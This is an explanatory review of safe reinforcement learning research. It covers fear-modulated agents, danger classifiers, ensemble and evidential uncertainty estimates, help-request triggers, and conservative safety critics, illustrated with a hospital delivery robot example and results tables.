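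In the main simulation, agents spent 1,000 episodes looking for a goal with a reward of 1 among painful cells that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Raising a fixed ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain but required more steps. At 0.9 the agent had too much pain and took too many steps, because fear kept it from the goal and the episode ended only when it got there. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and much faster. When the goal moved halfway through another simulation, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent fixed at 0.5 kept its old behaviour. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the flexible agent separately for each environment, so they claim only that some setting eases the conflict between safety and speed.

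In a T-shaped maze, the larger of two rewards lay behind a painful patch. Without fear, the agent chose the two sides about equally often, since discounting made the larger reward only slightly better. With more fear, it took the smaller, painless reward more often. The agent's separate record of punishment persists even when a later reward would outweigh the pain. This protects the agent from accumulating damage but can make it miss a worthwhile reward. In a simulation of chronic pain, an agent with constant fear struggled to finish its episodes because it stayed in place and kept receiving pain, while flexible fear let it move and reach the goal.

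### The jellyfish experiment

Mahajan and colleagues then tested the idea on 28 healthy adults in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colours, and the participant had to touch it or pull their hand back. They then received either a painful electric shock or nothing. For two of the colours, the correct response avoided the shock 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks came half the time in the first 120 trials whatever the participant did, and became controllable after that. If fear rises with uncertainty, people should pull back too readily at first and less so later.

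Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected from random responses and about 66 from perfect ones. The direct measures of behaviour did not confirm the prediction. The excess of withdrawals in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and its decline over time was far from significant (p = 0.76). In reaction times, neither the bias (p = 0.09) nor its decline (p = 0.15) was significant. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to noisy measures, which can't distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one. Movement also spoiled the skin-conductance recordings, which might have provided an independent sign of fear.

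Support for flexible fear comes from fitting four models to the data. The score below, the leave-one-out information criterion, estimates how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from shocks | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a constant preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
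| With that preference and fixed fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
| With that preference and flexible fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

The constant preference, which for most people favoured touching, accounts for most of the improvement. Fixed fear adds only 12 points for choices alone and 7 for choices and reaction times together. Making fear flexible adds another 84 and 91 points, respectively. But outcomes only became more predictable from the first half to the second, so uncertainty fell as practice and fatigue grew. Any influence that faded over the session might produce a similar gain. Mahajan and colleagues agree that a stricter test would also make some colours less predictable later.

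eLife's editors rated the evidence as convincing, but one reviewer disagreed sharply in the public reviews of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*. That reviewer called the task too artificial to say much about real threats, since few people would touch a stinging jellyfish again and again, and real jellyfish don't sting a hand for moving away. The reviewer also objected that the simulations never tested a simpler alternative, an ordinary learner with one value and a larger punishment. Mahajan and colleagues conceded that such a learner might behave similarly, and they no longer argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They defend it as a plausible account of how the brain implements sensitivity to punishment, because researchers know which brain regions are involved in fear.

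Another reviewer noted that the simulated agent needs training in the same environment to learn which actions count as withdrawal, and that it would face a lot of danger while training. Mahajan and colleagues answer that animals would have acquired this knowledge through evolution. A robot's designer would have to program the withdrawal response or let the robot learn it in a simulator.

The first reviewer also objected that a large enough predicted reward can outweigh any level of fear and lead the agent to its death. This objection applies to every system here that uses a weight to trade danger against reward. The reviewer suggested instead discarding options whose danger exceeds a fixed threshold.

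## Dangers in environments the agent has not seen

Discarding every action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold protects an agent in a new environment only if its estimates are accurate there. Kenton, Filos and colleagues tested this in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agents trained on a limited number of simulated layouts and then had one episode in each new layout, with no further learning. The new layouts contained the same dangers in different positions. This is like moving the delivery robot to a second hospital with the same kinds of corridors, crowds and loading bays.

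### Lava in a five-by-five grid

Each layout is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ends the episode. After 50 steps the episode ends with a reward of zero. Kenton and colleagues count stepping on the lava as a catastrophe and a timeout as an acceptable failure. In the easier setting, called Full, the agent sees the whole map. In the harder one, called Reveal, it uncovers the map through a 3-by-3 window as it moves, so it may have to explore before it knows where the goal is.

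The baseline is the DQN, the network that learns one reward value per action. With only a few training layouts, it can score perfectly by memorizing a route through each, without learning to avoid lava in general. Kenton and colleagues tried two main additions to the DQN.

The first is an ensemble of nine DQNs with different starting weights. The agent averages the nine values for each action and takes the action with the highest average. In one example from the paper, moving left leads into the lava, yet one of the nine networks ranks left highest. If that network valued the move at 0.9 and the other eight valued it at −0.8, the average would be −0.61, and the agent would choose another action. Averaging helps here by cancelling individual networks' errors. The agent never calculates a standard deviation, so it doesn't become more careful where the networks disagree.

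The other addition is a danger classifier, which Kenton and colleagues call a blocker:

1. During training, the agent stores every pair of state and action, with a label for whether a catastrophe occurred.
2. After the DQN has finished training, a separate network learns from these labels to output the probability that an action is catastrophic.
3. In a new layout, the agent submits its highest-valued action to the blocker. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the blocker rejects the action and the agent submits its next choice.
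4. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

The blocker is a safeguard that keeps its own record of every accident. The DQN's replay buffer, by contrast, holds only 10,000 entries, so old accidents drop out of it, as Lipton and colleagues warned. In the combined version, the nine networks propose actions and the blocker checks them.

Kenton and colleagues trained each type of agent on between 1 and 1,000 layouts and plotted the results. In the plots for Reveal, the scale for catastrophes runs from 0 to 9% of new layouts, and the scale for solved layouts is marked from 25% to 75%. The ensemble, the blocker and their combination all had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN, even with very few training layouts, but none eliminated them. The plain DQN still walked into lava on new layouts after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts. Showing the agent the whole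 map raised the share of layouts it solved but left the catastrophe rate about the same, so having to search for the goal doesn't seem to cause the lava deaths.

Training on more layouts might solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar gridworlds in which agents generalized perfectly after training on 10,000 of them. Training on that many environments is practical for 5-by-5 grids, but much less so for detailed simulations of a hospital.

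With more than 100 training layouts, a DQN with a blocker solved fewer new layouts than a DQN alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker rejected too many safe moves. The research group, OATML, writes in its summary that the modifications don't harm the percentage solved, but the paper is more specific about the blocker, so its account deserves more weight. The chance of a wrong rejection also grows with the length of the route. If a blocker wrongly rejects 5% of safe moves, a route of ten moves has a 40% chance of at least one wrong rejection. The agent then takes its second choice, which may lead it back to where it came from, and it can go back and forth until time runs out.

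A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if wrongly blocking an action is as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is 99 times worse, the agent should block any action whose probability of catastrophe is above 1%. But lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms, and the classifier may already produce too many. The blocker is also a single network, with no measure of how uncertain its predictions are. With an ensemble of blockers, the agent could use the lowest threshold only for actions on which they disagree.

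### Harm that arrives several steps later

A longer version of the paper, from July 2019, uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin through levels generated by a program. Kenton and colleagues trained ensembles of five agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. Each agent also learned a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state.

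Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, and OATML suspects that it made the agent's behaviour inconsistent from one moment to the next. One agent may have learned to take a long run and jump early, and another to walk to the edge and jump late. Either plan clears the pit, but an agent that follows the first for a few steps and then switches to the second may fall in. Switching plans is harmless in the gridworld, where every move takes effect at once, but in CoinRun momentum carries over from earlier actions.

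A blocker that looks one step ahead also fails when a catastrophe comes several steps after the action that caused it. A jump can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. Only the last action before the lava is labelled catastrophic, and by then the agent is already falling. The blocker can learn to reject that action, but the alternatives lead into the lava too. It needed to reject the take-off, which is labelled non-catastrophic. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A danger value learned by the Bellman update would not have it, because the update passes expected harm back to the take-off. Intrinsic fear would also cover the take-off if its fear radius were longer than the jump.

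Instead of blocking actions, Kenton and colleagues used the ensemble to decide when to call a human. They gave each state a score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five value functions, σ is their standard deviation, and the designer chooses the weights α and β. The agent requests help when U exceeds a threshold. α would naturally be negative, since a low value suggests trouble, and β would be positive. With α = −1 and β = 2, a ledge with a mean value of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −5. A second ledge with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 scores 0. If the threshold is −2, the agent asks for help only at the second ledge.

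Kenton and colleagues ran the agents through 1,000 new levels, with no human taking part, and measured how well U predicted a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten steps. They summarized the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before a catastrophe scores higher than a randomly chosen other moment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

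Including σ improved prediction of catastrophes one step away for agents that had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less for agents that had trained on 200 levels, possibly because agents with more training tend to agree, so σ adds little information beyond the mean. It also helped less for catastrophes ten steps away, which were harder to predict in general.

σ helped most one step before a catastrophe, when it was usually too late for a person to help. One step before a jump ends in lava, for example, the agent is already in mid-air, and a human at the controls couldn't save it. A useful warning has to come before take-off. Because catastrophes are rare, even an accurate detector can also raise many false alarms. If one moment in 500 comes just before a catastrophe, a detector that catches 90% of these moments and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises about 28 false alarms for every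 correct one.

### Asking for help after the mistake

Good prediction is useful only if the agent asks for help early enough to change the outcome. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, measured outcomes in an altered version of the game CoinRun. In training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and in the test it could be anywhere. An agent that has learned to run to the right looks competent in training, but when the coin is elsewhere, it jumps over the coin and keeps going. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. When the agent asked for help, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose the action for it.

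Trinh and colleagues tried five triggers based on the agent's own action probabilities, such as asking when no action has a high probability. With each of the five, the agent collected more coins than when it never asked, but it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Two further triggers used an anomaly detector trained on either the raw images of training levels or the agent's internal representations of those images. The detector that used internal representations did better.

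None of these triggers beat asking for help equally often at random moments. Random requests did significantly better than the action-based triggers and about as well as the anomaly detectors, probably because more of them came early in the level. Comparing only "help" with "no help" would not have shown this.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers for requesting help on the test levels themselves, which would not be possible in a real deployment. The trigger given the raw image activated 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger given the agent's internal representation activated 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to activate near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the internal representation doesn't include the coin. The agent could earn its full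 reward in training by running right, so training did not require it to represent the coin.

These triggers came from one network, so the results don't refute Kenton and colleagues' σ. However, training five networks on the same levels would encourage all of them to ignore the coin, and if they did, the coin couldn't make their outputs differ.

A monitor outside the agent avoids this problem. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues simulated a warehouse vehicle with a camera. They trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct 20,000 images of familiar obstacles, and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of uncertainty. The vehicle then drove about 70 episodes among obstacles of new shapes and colours. Uncertainty was high in some of the crashes and in very few of the safe episodes. Other crashes raised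 no alarm, perhaps because the detector missed the new obstacles or because the vehicle hit a wall. A novelty monitor can't be expected to catch a familiar danger that the agent handles badly, which is a reason to have a danger value as well.

### Testing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out what good estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty should do. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains in one environment and be higher in a very different one. An agent that acts on its epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster and cope better with altered environments than one that acts on aleatoric uncertainty.

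They added four methods to the DQN. Two are dropout and an ensemble, in which the spread of the mean predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. The other two relate each new state to the training data. Deep kernel learning uses a neural network to compress the state and then applies a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from known points. The evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover the neighbourhood of a state, and turns that density into a number of pseudo-observations n. It then blends its prediction with a deliberately vague prior:

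final estimate = (n_prior · prior + n · prediction) / (n_prior + n)

With n_prior set to 1, the vague prior has a weight of 1% in a familiar state with n = 99 and 99% in an unfamiliar state with n = 0.01. This weighting makes the agent uncertain in unfamiliar states.

The tests used three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, and landing a spacecraft. In the most extreme test, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the state with random noise at every step and checked whether epistemic uncertainty distinguished this noise from ordinary states. In milder tests, they added noise of increasing strength to the states, the actions or the dynamics.

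They also compared two ways of choosing actions. For an ensemble, epistemic sampling means picking one member at random and following its estimates. Aleatoric sampling means drawing one random outcome for each action from the predicted noise and choosing the action with the best draw.

| Method | Epistemic uncertainty fell during training | Detection of random states | Epistemic sampling beat aleatoric sampling |
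|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | Poor | Yes |
| Ensemble | No | Poor | Yes |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Very good | Does not separate the two kinds |
| Evidential network | Yes | Very good | Yes |

Disagreement between ensemble members was useful for choosing actions, including in altered environments, but it made a poor alarm. An alarm requires a given amount of disagreement to mean the same thing in every state, while choosing actions by picking a member at random only requires that each member makes reasonable estimates for the current state.

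Some features of the tests favour the two methods that did well. Random noise is about as unfamiliar as an input can be, so it is easier to detect than an unfamiliar hospital ward, which looks far more like a familiar one. Charpentier and one of the co-authors had also helped to develop the evidential method that performed best. A density estimate works on the network's compressed version of the state, so if the compression drops the coin, a CoinRun level with a misplaced coin looks normal.

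Altered actions were the hardest case, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them. A robot with a faulty motor may pass through states that all look familiar, even though its commands no longer have their usual effects.

### How disagreement becomes misleading

An ensemble's spread can be too small or too large, for different reasons. Shared training targets can make the members agree too readily. They can also make cautious methods less cautious. Many of these methods calculate one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble, such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and train every member towards it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) explains that this can produce an optimism bonus instead.

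The reversal is possible because changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose uncertainty lowers the target for state X by 2 points, and every point lost at X raises the estimate for state Y by 0.5. The estimate for Y then rises by 1 point. If Y's own deduction for uncertainty is only 0.3, its estimate ends up 0.7 higher than it would with no deductions. Training each ensemble member towards its own target and subtracting the spread at the end avoids this, because the subtraction can then only lower the estimate. In a safety critic, where the allowance for uncertainty is added, the same flaw could make some dangers look smaller than they would with no allowance.

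Unstable training has the opposite effect and makes ensemble members disagree where the agent has plenty of data. Each Bellman target moves when the network that computes it changes, so members may disagree because their estimates are fluctuating separately. Charpentier and colleagues found that the epistemic uncertainty of their ensembles didn't settle as training went on, and that one ensemble had trouble keeping its reward high in the pole-balancing task. They attribute the unsteady reward to too little exploration, and their tests don't establish that instability caused the disagreement. A designer can at least check for the problem by tracking disagreement on a fixed set of familiar states. If it doesn't shrink there, high disagreement elsewhere is weak evidence that a state is unfamiliar.

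Ensemble members can also disagree because several actions are equally good. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) had each member vote for an action in a 10-by-10 gridworld and used the variance of the vote counts to measure agreement. With eight members and four actions, the variance is 12 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split over all four. If the goal lies diagonally ahead and the members split evenly between up and right, the variance is 4, which is closer to the value for an even split over all four actions than to the value for a unanimous vote, though both moves are fine. Comparing the members' values for each action would avoid much of this problem, but a monitor that receives only the chosen actions can't make that comparison.

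Eilers and colleagues corrected for harmless splits by replacing the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one and subtracting the disagreement that remained. They then placed an unknown obstacle and the agent in every possible position:

| Monitor | Average probability of hitting the unknown obstacle | Average probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 0 |
| Vote disagreement | 0.39% | 11.5% |
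| Vote disagreement, corrected | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The raw votes account for most of the improvement. The correction requires knowing which object is unfamiliar, and a robot with that knowledge could just avoid the object. The calculation also assumes that the agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reports a further problem, that epistemic uncertainty collapses as models grow. It suggests that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones inside a single set of weights. Averaging reduces variation, so if each member of an ensemble is in effect the average of 16 independent sub-models, the spread between members is only a quarter of the spread between sub-models, and the members agree more closely even without new data.

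For the delivery robot's loading bay, a fourfold reduction in the critics' spread would lower the upper estimate of danger from 0.13 to 0.07, which is below the limit of 0.10, so the guardrail would let the robot through. Kirsch observed the collapse in models ranging from simple networks to large image classifiers, so the size of the effect in a safety critic is unknown. Splitting the large models into diverse sub-models recovered some of the lost uncertainty. Anyone who replaces a critic with a bigger one should set the danger limit again.

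### What newer work has changed

The agents in the 2019 and 2022 studies estimated values directly from the current state. Many newer agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to their actions, and practise inside it. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an ensemble can detect when this practice has become unreliable. It studied the kind of world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. This kind of model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current one and the action.

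The experiments covered four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs of a million steps for each. Five extra networks learned to predict the next code, and their disagreement was the measure of uncertainty. The trained models then generated sequences of 50 steps, some from unfamiliar starting points. With an older type of model, which predicts joint positions and speeds directly, such sequences became unstable and disagreement rose along with the error. The Dreamer-type model's sequences tended to drift back towards situations seen in training. The five networks made similar predictions for those situations, so the measured uncertainty fell while the model's prediction remained wrong.

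For example, the hospital robot's model might simulate a drive into the loading bay and, a few simulated seconds later, predict that the robot is in the quiet corridor. The robot's networks have learned the corridor well, and their predictions about it agree. If familiar situations are also rewarding, the model overestimates the reward, as Berger and colleagues observed. They describe their picture of the drift as qualitative rather than definitive.

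Berger and colleagues regard an ensemble's disagreement about a single step as reliable, whereas Charpentier and colleagues found ensembles to be poor detectors. The findings probably differ because the networks predicted different things. Berger's networks learned to predict the next code from recorded experience, which contains the correct answer, while Charpentier's learned long-run values from targets that were themselves estimates. Ensembles seem more trustworthy for one-step predictions than for values, but a long chain of one-step predictions can still go wrong without warning.

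Several newer designs no longer use the plain variance of an ensemble's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that this variance mixes the model's lack of knowledge with randomness in the outcomes. A filter based on it may reject safe actions merely because their results vary, or allow unsafe ones that the model has never encountered. Like Vlastelica and colleagues' measure, the paper's measure compares the ensemble members' whole predicted distributions, but its alarm threshold still needs calibration.

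For ensembles of distributional critics, which predict a range of returns, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) gives a formula, first proposed in 2020, that splits the total variance into epistemic variance, from disagreement between critics, and aleatoric variance, from chance. Suppose one critic predicts returns of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another predicts 4 or 14. At both the low and the high end, each critic is 2 away from their average, so the epistemic variance is 2 squared, or 4. The averages are 2 and 12, which gives an aleatoric variance of 25. These add up to 29, the variance of all four numbers. A robot that used the total to judge unfamiliarity would treat this action as very unfamiliar, even though most of the variance comes from chance.

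*UNIQ* (2026) calls ensemble disagreement a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in unseen regions, a much more favourable verdict than Charpentier and colleagues reached. The work it cites comes largely from supervised learning, where the training targets stay fixed. *UNIQ* also notes that the size of the disagreement depends on the task, so a standard deviation of 0.08 may be alarming in one task and normal in another. It therefore rescales the disagreement by conformal calibration, a family of methods that set error margins from a model's errors on held-out data. The usual guarantee for these margins assumes that new cases resemble the held-out ones, and a changed environment can break that assumption.

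*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector that does not use uncertainty estimates. It monitors a trained agent and compares how well two fitted models support each observed transition and the same transition in reverse. The detector looks for corrupted observations, changed dynamics and faults in carrying out actions. Faults in carrying out actions were the hardest for the methods Charpentier and colleagues tested.

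## Safety critics that are more cautious where data are thin

A safety critic learns from harm labels as sparse as those of the blocker in CoinRun, but the Bellman update passes the harm back to earlier actions. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, write the update for a cost c of 0 or 1 as:

Q_C(s,a) ← c + (1 − c) · γ · Q_C(s′,a′)

The factor 1 − c stops the calculation at the first violation, so the danger value can't rise above 1. The discount factor γ lowers the danger value of more distant harm. With γ = 0.95, a certain collision 20 steps away has a danger value of 0.36, and a danger limit of 0.5 wouldn't stop the robot until 13 steps before impact.

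The critic cannot learn which earlier actions lead to harm until the agent has had its first accident. SQRL (Srinivasan et al., 2020) therefore adds a pre-training phase in which the agent explores both safe and unsafe states. Afterwards, the agent discards any action proposed by the policy if the critic gives it a danger value above the limit.

A filter can only choose among the actions that the task policy proposes. If the delivery robot is driving fast towards a person and its policy proposes only small changes of direction, the filter may reject them all. Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, hands control to a second policy in such cases. This recovery policy doesn't have to complete the delivery, so it can brake or back away. The task policy resumes control once its proposals pass the filter.

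Both designs depend on the critic's estimate. In a part of the building where the robot has hardly driven, a low danger value may only mean that nothing has happened there yet.

### Handing over control when the critic is unsure

Shithil and Liu's SEVI adds a second trigger to the recovery scheme. The recovery policy takes over if the danger value is above one threshold or the epistemic uncertainty is above another.

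SEVI estimates uncertainty with one network instead of an ensemble. For each action, the network outputs a mean danger m, on a log-odds scale, and three numbers ν, α and β that describe the evidence behind it. The epistemic variance is β / (ν · (α − 1)). ν works like a count of supporting observations, so raising it from 1 to 10 with the others fixed divides the variance by ten. Shithil and Liu checked the uncertainty on a fixed failure region and found that it fell as they trained on more of the region's data.

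They tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling a block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on a real robot arm that had to insert a USB connector. The arm trained for three sessions of three hours with each method. The recovery policy came from human operators, who steered the robot away from near-failures 150 to 200 times per task. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training:

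| Method | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or recovery | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| SQRL-style critic with recovery | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, danger trigger only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, danger and uncertainty triggers | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Adding the uncertainty trigger reduced unsafe events by 23.5% across the three tasks. With the danger trigger alone, SEVI did no better overall than the SQRL-style critic, so the improvement seems to come from the uncertainty rather than from a more accurate danger value. Success on the USB task also rose from 66% to 83%, so the robot didn't become safer by giving up. The SQRL-style critic is Shithil and Liu's own version, with SEVI's recovery policy attached, so the table doesn't show how the original SQRL would perform.

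Shithil and Liu also present speed as an advantage over ensembles. On the USB task, SEVI's critic needed 2.6 milliseconds per decision and an ensemble needed 8.2. The arm made ten decisions a second, so either would have been fast enough.

### Raising the danger of unfamiliar actions

A designer can also build the caution into the danger value itself. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. They adapted a method that keeps reward estimates low for actions outside the data, and reversed its sign. Their critic minimizes this loss:

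L = ½ · E_data[(Q_C(s,a) − y)²] + α · (E_data[Q_C(s,a)] − E_policy[Q_C(s,a)])

The first part is the ordinary Bellman error, with y as the target. In the second part, E_data averages over the recorded actions and E_policy over the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Because the E_data term is added and the E_policy term is subtracted, minimizing L lowers the estimated danger of recorded actions and raises that of the policy's actions.

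The size of the effect is easy to derive for a critic that stores a separate value for each action. In a given state, let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, and d(a) the share of recorded actions that are a. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

−α · π(a) + α · d(a) + d(a) · (Q_C − y) = 0

Q_C = y + α · (π(a)/d(a) − 1)

Suppose the delivery robot's policy chooses routes A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, while the routes make up 60%, 5% and 35% of the recorded trips. The targets are the mean dangers from before, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. With α = 0.02, the estimated danger of route B, the loading bay, rises to 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.10. The ensemble's upper estimate also ruled out B, but this critic needs only one network.

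The formula overestimates the policy's average danger, which rises from 0.050 to 0.076, but not the danger of every action. The danger of route A falls from 0.02 to 0.013, because the robot has recorded A more often than its policy now chooses it. The formula also compares how often each action appears in the policy and in the data, but ignores the number of trips. If these frequencies match, it adds nothing, whether the robot has made 20 trips or 20,000. If d(a) is zero, no squared error keeps the estimated danger low, so in a table it rises without limit. In a neural network, only the shared weights limit it.

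The agent then uses the critic in two ways. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes the estimated danger while the policy trains, and a filter checks actions before the agent takes them. The filter's limit is (1 − γ) · (χ − f), where χ is the allowed failure probability and f is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a failure rate of 1%, the limit is 0.0002. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' practical version, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger, even if none passes the filter, so the limit hardly affects the choice.

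They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here Δ is the critic's average overestimate, δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε_C is the largest change in expected failures that the new policy's next action causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · ε_C, and the overestimate subtracts 100 · Δ. A larger overestimate therefore makes the guarantee stronger, and it cancels the last term when Δ is about 14 times ε_C.

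In five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. One of those methods, which used an ensemble's uncertainty in its safety critic, also reached almost zero failures, but much later. Some failures remained even with χ set to zero, because the critic is inaccurate at the start of training.

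### Why exaggerated danger can stall learning

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that a conservative critic can cause the policy's actions to shift in poor directions. Their agents use DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. DDPG improves the policy by shifting each action in the direction that most increases Q_R − λ · Q_C. The shift therefore depends on how steeply the danger value Q_C changes with the action, not on how high it is.

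Suppose the robot is heading for a person. Driving straight on has a danger of 0.30, and steering ten degrees to the left has a danger of 0.10. The danger falls by 0.02 per degree, which gives the policy a clear signal to turn. If the conservative term raises the two values to 0.95 and 0.94, the slope is only 0.001 per degree. The multiplier λ would then have to be 20 times as large to have the same effect, which would magnify every error in the critic.

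The added amount depends on π(a)/d(a), so it has a slope of its own, which steers the policy from rare actions toward common ones, even where the common ones are more dangerous. Adding the same amount to both values would do no harm, since the slope would stay the same.

Bethell and colleagues compared three critics' danger maps with the true one in CarGoal2, a simulated driving task with hazards. The mean squared error in the slope was 0.58 for a plain safety critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for their own Uncertain Safety Critic. The 83% reduction reported in their abstract is relative to the plain critic. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe places, at 0.04, compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. This suggests it could still serve as a guardrail, which only has to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, even though its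 slopes mislead a learning policy. But the maps come from a single task.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues' remedy is to add caution mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. Their uncertainty score needs only one network. For an action a in state s, let g be the gradient of Q_C(s,a) with respect to the network's weights, a list of numbers that shows how strongly each weight affects this danger value. The score is:

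u(s,a) = gᵀ · (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ · g

The sum runs over the samples in a training batch, and δI is a small constant term that keeps the matrix invertible. If many samples in the batch depend on the same weights as the action, the data constrain those weights tightly and u is small. If hardly any do, a slight change to one sample could change the danger value a lot, and u is large.

For example, a critic might have one weight that affects only corridors and another that affects only loading bays. A batch contains 99 corridor samples and one loading-bay sample, each with a gradient of 1 for its own weight, and δ is 1. The score is then 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 for a corridor and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the loading bay. The calculation uses no harm labels, so the score measures how well the data cover an action, not whether the critic's prediction is right.

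The score then sets a weight:

w(s,a) = log(1 + u(s,a)) × (2 if Q_C(s,a) is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

The logarithm keeps extreme scores from dominating. The corridor's weight is about 0.01. The loading bay's is 0.41, or 0.81 if the critic already rates it as more dangerous than average. So an uncertain place that looks harmless gets half as much extra caution as an equally uncertain one that looks dangerous. This is questionable for the loading bay, which may look harmless only because the robot has seen so little of it.

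The critic minimizes the usual Bellman error plus a weighted comparison:

½ · (Q_C(s,a) − y)² + ½ · w(s,a) · [log Σ exp(z(s,a′)) − z(s,a)]

Here z is the danger value standardized by the batch mean and standard deviation, a is the recorded action, and the actions a′ are random alternatives in the same state. As printed, this comparison has the opposite sign to the conservative critic's, so minimizing it raises the danger value of the recorded action and lowers those of the alternatives. This concentrates caution on recorded actions that are uncertain and costly. But if the code follows the printed formula, the term does not raise the danger value of an action the agent has never tried, and may lower it.

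After each update, a refinement step works on the least certain samples:

1. The program ranks the stored samples by u and selects the most uncertain ones.
2. For each of these, it finds the nearest state-action pairs that the critic predicts with confidence.
3. It interpolates between their danger values to create an artificial target.
4. It trains the critic towards that target, while a further penalty keeps the critic close to its previous version.

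Interpolation works if danger changes gradually from place to place, but it can fail where danger changes abruptly. If the nearby places with confident estimates are all stretches of quiet corridor, the artificial danger target for the loading bay will be low. Interpolation also adds no observations, so it can reduce the measured uncertainty without the robot having learned anything new about the bay.

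### What the critic achieved

Bethell and colleagues tested the critics on four driving tasks, a robot arm that reaches for a target (FetchReach) and a simulated runner with a speed limit (HalfCheetah). Each cell gives the mean reward and then the mean cost per episode:

| Task | Cost limit | DDPG without constraint | Plain safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
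| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

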